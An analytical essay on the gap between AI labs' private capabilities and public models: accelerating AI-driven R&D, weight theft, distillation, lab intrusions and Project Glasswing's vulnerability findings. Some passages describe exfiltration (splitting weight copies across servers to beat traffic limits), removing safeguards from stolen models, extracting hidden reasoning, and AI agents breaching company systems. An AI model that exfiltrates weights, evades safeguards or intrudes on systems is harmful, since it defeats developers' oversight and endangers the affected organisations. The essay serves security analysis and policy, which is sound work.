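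The delay can also grow gradually. If it rises from three months to nine over two years, the public sees only nine months' worth of progress each year, or 10.5 points instead of 14. Outsiders might conclude that AI was slowing down. By the end of the two years they would have missed seven points, which they would see all at once if the delay went back to three months.

EternalBlue is the extreme case because its delay fell from more than five years to zero. Most known delays for AI models last months, which limits the jump as long as *g* stays the same.

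### When AI speeds up the research

If private models make research faster, *g* rises inside the laboratory first. Suppose it doubles from 14 to 28 points a year while the delay stays at six months. For the next six months, the public still sees the old rate because it is getting models from before the change, while the gap grows from 7 points to 14. The table shows the size of the jump if the whole delay then disappears.

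| Delay removed | Jump at 14 points a year | Jump at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 3.5 | 7 |
| **6 months** | 7 | 14 |
| **12 months** | 14 | 28 |

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic describes AI at AL4 as "leading" the work.

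By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic arrived at the figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels, so Anthropic's model graded its own contribution. A consistent grading bias would affect the trend less than the 26% figure itself, but the rise from under 1% to 26% could still exaggerate the change. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement would have been enough to raise them all to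 that level.

The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). People still have to supervise the work Claude leads, which would lower that figure, but Claude also helps with most of the other 74%, which would raise it.

Staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure how fast its models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power and AI use. They concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have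 been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

Most of the support comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Its scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than other developers do.

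METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace exactly doubled, then without AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but these estimates came from informal polls and interviews. If they are even roughly right, most of the gain in individual productivity had not turned into faster progress overall.

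METR's data included three recent models that Anthropic had not released. One had finished training in July and had been private for at least three months when METR published its findings on 5 November. At the doubled rate, as much progress goes unseen in a three-month delay as in a six-month delay before.

Outsiders may also learn late that a model has crossed a danger threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review became public almost four months after 15 July.

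### Two mathematics announcements from OpenAI

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had achieved a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students held only days earlier. Google DeepMind announced the same score for one of its models two days later, so OpenAI had the capability months before the public did, but its lead over its nearest rival was much smaller.

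The delay *d* in the model above therefore includes both the time until outsiders learn that a capability exists and the time until they can use it. The first may be short and the second much longer, and outsiders can use the time in between to prepare. After the Olympiad announcement, mathematicians and teachers knew about the capability well before anyone outside could use it. With EternalBlue, the public learned of the exploit and got a working copy on the same day.

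In the second case, in October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it still had not released. A claim the previous month about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, was based on the same model's work. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, from The Next Web, reported that the collection included a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Many manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

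Here the results became public, but the capability that produced them stayed private. Readers could use a correct theorem immediately without access to the model that proved it, just as the makers of WannaCry could use EternalBlue without the skill to write it. This case fits better than the Olympiad model with the premise that a whole store can become usable at once. A developer that privately built up software exploits could release, or lose, hundreds of them in the same way.

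The limit in this case was how fast mathematicians could check the results. They can't read 722 papers in a week, and a result that nobody trusts is of little use to them. An attacker can test an exploit more easily, by seeing whether it works on the target machine.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 looked like a jump in AI capabilities to many people. Goldstein called the model's abilities revolutionary in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, including one that had gone unnoticed in an operating system for 27 years and another in a line of code that tests had run five million times. Anthropic engineers without formal security training could ask the model for a way into a system in the evening and have a working exploit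 by morning. One technologist told Goldstein that Mythos was well beyond earlier models in its ability to link several exploits with little help.

R&D World relayed a post by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who used Epoch's index to present Mythos as a more incremental step. It also reported objections from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with conventional programs that scan code for flaws or said how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. Without this information, it is hard to judge how much of the achievement was new.

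The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability specifically. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a month after the Mythos announcement, it reported results above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. These results are compatible with Naam's, because a general index averages many abilities, and one can rise faster than the rest.

Small general gains can also produce a large change in performance on tasks with many steps. Suppose an attack needs ten steps in a row to succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack in 0.8^10, or about 11%, of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 60%. An improvement that looks ordinary on a test of single steps can therefore make an attack that rarely worked succeed more often than not.

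Another common measure could not settle the question. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's result for Mythos as "at least" 16 hours. That is near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure, so a model slightly above the trend and one far above it might both have got the same result.

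Anthropic's unreleased models suggest that Mythos was an early public sign of faster progress, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A single step up at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the public models, but not the rapid improvement that continued in later internal models. The internal data add less than this suggests, because an earlier Anthropic document had already put the acceleration at about 1.7, and the latest internal models raised the estimate only to 1.9.

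Mythos was probably close to the trend in general ability and above it in hacking. Public knowledge jumped because Anthropic announced thousands of flaws the model had found on a single day. Access stayed limited to selected companies, which could use the model to look for flaws in important software. Outsiders could not tell how long Anthropic's lead would last. Goldstein cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind, while Axios' source thought OpenAI was already finishing a similar model.

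### Openness and sudden change

Publishing everything might prevent any jumps that hidden progress causes, but Anthropic says it would also speed up its rivals. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

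The commercial motive is a reason to be suspicious of the safety argument, but doesn't refute it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when most leading developers still published their research. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are close to the front. A leader then can't slow down without losing its place. In his example, making a finished system controllable takes another six months. A developer that is a year ahead can do this work and stay ahead, but one that is two months ahead would fall behind a less careful rival.

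Publication can also cause the jump it is meant to prevent. A developer that releases a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, cuts the public's delay to zero in a day. In the delay model, the size of the jump depends only on how long the developer waited, so a voluntary release after a year causes as large a jump as a leak after a year. Publishing small improvements often would keep each jump small, but it would also help rivals the most. Unlike a leak, planned publication lets the developer warn people first.

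Bostrom saw a risk that closed development could let one company get far ahead through a single discovery. Computing power is spread across many countries and owners, but access to secret breakthroughs "might be more lumpy, stochastic, and local". He was discussing who would end up with power over AI, but the same unevenness would make the gap between a laboratory and the public larger and harder to predict. He also thought openness could help a small group overtake the rest, because when everyone draws on the same published ideas, the group may need only one more insight.

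Developments that surprise the public may not surprise specialists who have followed the trend for months. But outside experts can evidently misjudge a laboratory's pace when they lack its data, even if the people inside see nothing sudden. thezvi thought METR's findings should have surprised nobody, because people at the leading companies had been saying much the same in public. Yet METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, though both follow the field closely.

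Bostrom distinguishes openness about methods from openness about capabilities. Disclosing what a system can do, and what its developer expects next, helps governments and others plan without revealing how to build it. He thought the overall effect was mixed, since news of a rival's progress can also intensify a race. METR's work at Anthropic came close to this kind of openness about capabilities. It gave outsiders an estimate of the pace of progress and rough training dates for some unreleased models, both of which they need to judge how large a jump in capabilities could be. However, they have to take much of the reasoning behind the estimate on trust.

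## What a thief gains from an AI model or a training method

Theft could close the gap between a developer's private models and public ones overnight. Anyone who downloaded EternalBlue in April 2017 had a working exploit within minutes. What a thief gets from an AI company varies much more. It could be a whole model, knowledge of how to train one, a large collection of a model's answers, or just the use of a model until the company notices.

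### Four kinds of loss

The weights are the most valuable thing to copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, examines how to protect them. Developers spend heavily on data, algorithms and computing power to produce weights, which RAND calls the "crown jewels" of their work. A thief who has them can run the model without oversight, retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and read the reasoning that the developer hides from customers. But the weights don't include the training data or the training method, so the thief would still have to work out how to build the next model, although the stolen one could help with that research.

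The thief also needs hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy just fits on a server with eight H200s. A company with millions of customers needs many such servers, but a criminal group that wants to break into banks might need only one, which it could rent by the hour. Hardware therefore limits how many copies a thief can run, but a well-funded group could run a few.

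To use a leaked training method, a thief has to train a model with it, which takes researchers, data and months of computing. The method then improves every later model too, while stolen weights go out of date. It helps most where chips are scarce. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts US computing power for AI at about 16 times China's. If American methods also needed only a quarter as much computing for the same result (an invented figure), Chinese developers would effectively have a sixty-fourth of the American capacity, and stealing the methods would bring them back to a sixteenth. The owner can't take back a leaked method. A court can punish the person who took it, but can do little about a foreign state that uses it.

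Distillation lets someone partly copy a model without a break-in. The copier signs up as a customer, sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. This requires a base model and chips, and the copy is strongest in the subjects the questions covered. If the developer closes the accounts, the copier still has the answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the copy can acquire advanced abilities without the original's safeguards.

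The remaining loss is unauthorised use of a model that the developer offers only to selected people. The intruder needs no chips because the model runs on the developer's servers. The developer can cut off access at any time, but the intruder keeps whatever the model has already produced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. An intruder with similar access for a few weeks could build a stockpile of ordinary zero-days.

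The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Loss | What the taker receives | What else the taker needs | When it is useful | Whether the owner can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaked exploit** | A finished attack on one product | An ordinary computer | Immediately | Mostly, once users install a patch |
| **Copied weights** | The whole model | Servers and engineers | Days to weeks | No |
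| **Leaked training method** | A better way to train models | Chips, data and researchers | Months | No, though it loses value as others find it |
| **Distillation** | A partial copy | A base model, chips and many accounts | Weeks to months | The owner can stop further copying only |
| **Misuse of restricted access** | Answers, while access lasts | Almost nothing | Immediately | The owner can end access but not recall the answers |

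A patch can make a leaked exploit useless, but a stolen model is still useful after software makers fix the flaws it has found. The thief can tell it to look for more, or use it for something unrelated to hacking. The model loses its advantage as defenders get better models, but it remains as capable as it was when it was stolen.

### How long a terabyte takes to copy

Size gives AI developers a defence that the NSA didn't have. The trillion-parameter model above is one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits (10^8 bits) a second, copying it takes:

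8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^8 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

The table compares this with an exploit of 100 kilobytes and 10 megabytes of documents about a training method.

| Outgoing speed | Exploit | Documents | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 gigabits a second** | Under a thousandth of a second | Under a hundredth of a second | 13 minutes |
| **100 megabits a second** | Under a hundredth of a second | Under a second | 22 hours |
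| **1 megabit a second** | Under a second | 80 seconds | 93 days |

A developer can therefore limit the outgoing traffic from machines that hold weights. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls. The limits have little effect on service if the machines only send text. For example, a server that produces 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each, sends only 0.32 megabits a second, so a limit of 1 megabit a second wouldn't slow it. The NSA couldn't have protected EternalBlue this way, because an exploit is small enough to send over any connection that can handle email.

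A thief who controlled 100 such servers could get around the limit by copying a different part of the model from each, finishing in about a day, so the developer also has to watch total traffic. Storing the weights less precisely, at half a byte each, would halve the time. An insider with physical access to the machines could carry out a terabyte on a drive smaller than a phone. Slowing traffic does almost nothing to protect a training method, as the middle column shows.

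### RAND's security levels and where developers stand

Nevo and colleagues also proposed five security levels (SLs) for AI developers, each based on the attackers it should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whatever is easiest
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: the usual operations of the most capable state agencies
- SL5: those agencies' top-priority operations

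Researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack AI model weights and estimated which groups could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Defenders who stop most of these attacks are still exposed if an attacker needs only one.

SL5, the top security level, is hard to reach. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, and requires only that a system could "plausibly" stop them. Two years after the RAND report, people were still turning SL5 into rules that a data centre could follow.

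Developers don't publish their security level (SL). In *Security*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers had just finished SL2 and were moving into SL3, with perhaps some work on SL4. Anthropic's description of its 2025 controls roughly fits this guess, since the company aimed them mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

Former and current OpenAI staff gave a harsher account in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters investigation from November 2026. They said that most of the company's code was in one repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of many unrelated projects. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it. Staff also modified the "sandboxes" where they test models, and did not always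 check the changes for security problems.

OpenAI replied that the repository doesn't contain the company's weights, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source said that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, a large enough shift to suggest that managers had come to share some of the concerns.

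Competition is a large part of what makes AI models hard to protect. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a 2026 overview by multipliercg, similarly describes security teams trying to improve protection without slowing development. It adds that most of the leading Chinese models known to multipliercg have open weights, so there is nothing to steal.

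### What intruders have taken so far

As of November 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights. Intruders have repeatedly reached other things.

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. The New York Times first reported the intrusion in July 2024. After the hack, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, shared his internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with board members.

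In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information on behalf of China. The files were about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, so they would have helped a company train models, but they didn't include a model.

In July 2025, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally posted a private xAI key on the code-sharing site GitHub, the journalist Brian Krebs reported. Anyone who found the key could use it to send requests to about 50 of xAI's models, but not to download them.

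In the best-known report of unauthorised access to a restricted model, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had used Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's habits that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the worker then gave others access to the model. The group reportedly didn't use it for attacks.

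Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a possible breach of Mythos, but its statements at the time did not confirm the reported use of the model. It had found no sign that anyone had got beyond a supplier's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The incident involved access to the model, not theft of its weights.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online group could get into Anthropic's Mythos, China already had. He offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion. More convincingly, he pointed out that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 40 companies, where thousands of people probably had access, and that each addition to the list made a leak more likely.

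Two groups of security researchers went further into developers' own systems later that year. In July, three people from Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there got into some internal systems, including the main code repository. In October, the start-up Cathedral broke into Anthropic. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for several days and failed, then its AI agents found a way in through another company's business software in under 12 hours. The agents saw Slack messages, meeting transcripts and salary data. Anthropic said that the agents did not reach source code or weights, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity, and that it ended the access the same day.

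Also in October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, which summarises a Vox report, states that OpenAI had no sign that he had improperly obtained weights, source code or customer data. A former OpenAI researcher quoted there said that internal conversations can reveal how a company trains its models even if nobody takes the weights.

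Messages and documents are easier to reach than weights because hundreds of employees need to read them. On this record, algorithmic insight is more exposed than weights, and it is also the one that traffic limits can't protect. But the record leaves out the thieves who matter most. Unlike Hacktron and Cathedral, a foreign agency would not report itself, and the developer might never notice the theft.

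### The distillation campaigns

Distillation is the best-documented loss. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Next Web gives the breakdown as over 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and 150,000, or less than 1%, for DeepSeek, the most famous of the three. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a month or two, so no single account needed to look unusual.

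In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to those already accused. It alleged that the companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly reached the models through "transfer stations", grey-market services that forward requests and disguise their origin. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes some of the recommended responses, such as giving suspected copiers a weaker model without telling them.

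The published details don't establish the agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. The advisory says DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after R1's release in January 2025. Two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, weren't available until after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek updated several times, but the list still doesn't show how DeepSeek built the original R1.

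The practice is not limited to Chinese companies. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's outputs to train xAI's models.

How much someone gains by copying a model depends partly on whether they can see its reasoning. OpenAI tested this by training copies of one "student" model on different material from a stronger "teacher". Some students learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers normally see, and others learned from the teacher's exact reasoning. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the second group generally did better on hacking tests and kept an advantage after further training.

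OpenAI has therefore concentrated on hiding the reasoning. In its own tests, automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra's. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation less useful but doesn't end it, because a student model can still learn something from ordinary answers. OpenAI was also acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

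Outsiders can't distill a model that only the developer's staff can use, but that protection weakens once the developer sells a similar one. Anthropic released Claude Fable to give the public some of Mythos's abilities, and the agencies allege that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. If they are right, some of what made Mythos valuable may have reached the public through Fable and then Kimi K3, without anyone breaking into Anthropic. Distillation hasn't fully closed the gap between Chinese and American models, though. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

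### One state or many attackers

If a model's weights were stolen, probably only one well-equipped state would have them at first. If the leading developers are somewhere near SL3, states are the attackers most likely to succeed, and they have the chips to run a large model. They also have good reason to keep the theft secret, because publishing the weights would alert the developer and give the model to every other rival. The early months might resemble 2016, when Buckeye used an NSA tool to spy on a few targets and nobody outside the group knew.

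One state could still do a great deal of harm with a stolen model. An exploit helps it enter one kind of system, while a model could help its hackers, weapons designers and AI researchers at the same time. China's smaller supply of chips would limit how many copies it could run, but a spy agency can choose the most valuable uses for them.

If a thief published what they stole, many more attackers could use it. Someone might publish for money, in protest or to ruin the company. Investigators never publicly established why the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's hacking tools. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Within days, a programmer had released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. No wave of attacks followed, but LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so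 the case is better evidence of how fast weights spread than of how much harm they do.

Once people run a model on their own hardware, the developer can't see what they ask or enforce its safeguards. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards then become "effectively meaningless" (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Defenders would benefit too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because closed models' safeguards had wrongly flagged its work as an attack.

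Defenders would gain less from a stolen model than from one its developer chose to publish, because banks, hospitals and cloud providers would hesitate to run stolen property, while criminals would not. The developer could reduce this disadvantage by quickly giving defenders access to the same model through its own service.

Even after publication, the attacks would probably start more slowly than WannaCry did. Attackers would have to download a terabyte, rent servers, strip out the safeguards and find flaws in their targets. That might take skilled groups days or weeks, and others longer. Different attackers would find different flaws, so no single patch or kill switch would stop them. The attacks could continue for as long as the model could find new flaws.

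A thief could come closer to repeating the events of 2017 by running the model privately, collecting several hundred working exploits and putting those online instead of the model. The exploits would fit in a small download and run on ordinary computers, and software makers would have to patch all of them at once.

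## What defenders can do with early warning

If a thief published several hundred working exploits at once, software makers could only begin repairs after the attacks had started. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to let repairs begin before attacks by giving Claude Mythos Preview first to organisations that could use it for that work. The value of that head start depends on what defenders can fix before others gain similar capabilities.

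### When disclosure helps

Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity," while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships." In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) asked when each slogan is right. He pointed out that disclosure can help both attackers and defenders, so the answer depends on which side gains more. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called his model "semi-mathematical" because he ranked its factors as high or low instead of giving them numbers.

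Whether disclosure helps defenders depends partly on how much an attacker learns from each attack. An intruder who steps on a hidden mine learns where one mine was and may not survive to tell anyone, so a map of the minefield would help attackers greatly. The army would gain little by publishing the map, because outsiders can't teach it much about where to put mines. Someone attacking a program, by contrast, can install a copy and try a million inputs without risk. Secrecy therefore hides a program's flaws less well than it hides mines, and openness lets other programmers find and fix those flaws.

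Swire concluded that no logical or necessary difference separates computer security from physical security. Aitel (2004), who worked for the security company Immunity, called this simply wrong, arguing that people know whether somebody stole their chair today but not whether somebody hacked them. This complicates decisions about disclosure, because defenders who can't see attacks can't tell whether attackers already know a secret, and therefore can't tell how much they would give away by publishing it.

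### Why software's habits transfer poorly to AI

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It described the staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them noted that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them.

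*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argued that both sides were relying on software security, a field where disclosure works unusually well. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers might well have found the flaw without the disclosure.

In their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe ask similar questions about any piece of knowledge. Would attackers get it without the publication, and could they use it? Would defenders already know about the danger? Does a remedy exist, and how hard is it to spread? The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A finished exploit widens that zone to include people with almost no skill, as the NSA leak did.

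They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI can take the place of a person in a conversation, a phone call or a trade, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are slow to change. They considered only security, and the other benefits of open science might still justify publishing.

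The mail program with the missing length check is the easy case because one team can fix the faulty line and everyone knows what to do next.

Persuasion is harder to defend against. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which is usually sensible. A company can insist on calling back before it pays anyone, but each company has to adopt the rule separately. A general warning about fake text may also make readers distrust text that is true.

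Software that detects AI output has limits. In a test of Grover, a model built to generate fake news for research, a detector filtered out the articles it recognised. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector was retrained on many of them. Detecting fake voices would also require monitoring phone calls, and would sometimes block real callers.

With biological weapons, a useful warning may be dangerous. If a developer announces only that its model could help someone make a pathogen, vaccine makers don't know which pathogen to prepare for. If it gives the details, it may help attackers make the pathogen. Even a known virus may have no quick remedy, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine for HIV. Broad measures such as disease surveillance would help against many pathogens, but they take a long time to build.

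Developers could instead try to correct the model so that it refuses to help. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) warned in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that correcting a flaw in an AI model can require expensive retraining, can make the model worse at legitimate tasks, and may not be possible at all. Developers also cannot correct copies that other people run on their own machines.

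### The adaptation buffer

Shevlane and Dafoe mostly compared publishing with not publishing, though they noted that researchers could share some tools privately. During an adaptation buffer, the time before a new capability becomes widely available, a developer can take a middle course and give defenders the capability itself, which may help them more than a description would.

For the buffer to be long enough, it has to satisfy:

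buffer − delay before defenders get access ≥ time to find + confirm + fix + install

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trail the leaders by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that is right, and choosing and connecting the defenders takes a month, the defenders have three to six months left before open-weight models catch up. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. Aspen Digital (2026) gives 43 days as the median time to resolve a flaw on the US government's list of flaws that attackers already use. If finding a flaw takes 30 days and confirming it takes another 30, the total is 117 days, which fits into six months but not into three.

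This assumes that maintainers can start fixing each flaw as soon as they receive it. If they can fix 100 flaws a month and receive 500 at once, they need five months to fix them all, however quickly the model found them. For persuasion or biological weapons, fixing the problem may take years, so a buffer of a few months allows only partial measures.

### Who got Mythos and what they found

Anthropic launched its Project Glasswing programme on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join. In October the company merged Glasswing with a scheme for vetted security professionals and created three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

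Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first results on 22 May. Most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false-alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times as many patches as usual.

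Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical. One confirmed flaw, in the wolfSSL encryption library, would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website.

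People often quote these figures without explaining which stage of the work they describe. The table puts them in order.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| **22 May** | More than 10,000 | High or critical flaws found by partners, chiefly in their own software |
| **22 May** | 23,019 | Possible flaws in open-source projects, at any severity |
| **22 May** | 1,596 reported, 97 patched | Open-source flaws at any severity |
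| **22 May** | 530 reported, 75 patched | Open-source flaws rated high or critical |
| **Early September** | 421 patched | Open-source flaws at any severity |
| **2 November** | 37,966 | Possible open-source flaws from Mythos and other Claude models |
| **2 November** | 5,087 reported, 629 patched | Open-source flaws at any severity |

In June, writers were still citing 97 patches out of 1,596 reports because Anthropic had not updated its public dashboard. An editorial in the Times Leader credits Glasswing with more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but cites no source. The figure could refer to partners' findings at every severity, which Anthropic has not published in detail.

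### Why so few patches

In May, Anthropic offered three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still within the 90 days that its policy then allowed, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

The first reason no longer applied by November. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those reports after 164 days. The true share could be higher if maintainers fixed many flaws silently, or if Anthropic later removed many of the May reports as duplicates. But maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month both from May to September and afterward, while the number of reports more than tripled.

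Companies fixing their own code were much faster. Customers used Claude Security, a scanning tool Anthropic sells, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on general sale, so having programmers who could change the code evidently mattered more than having the best model.

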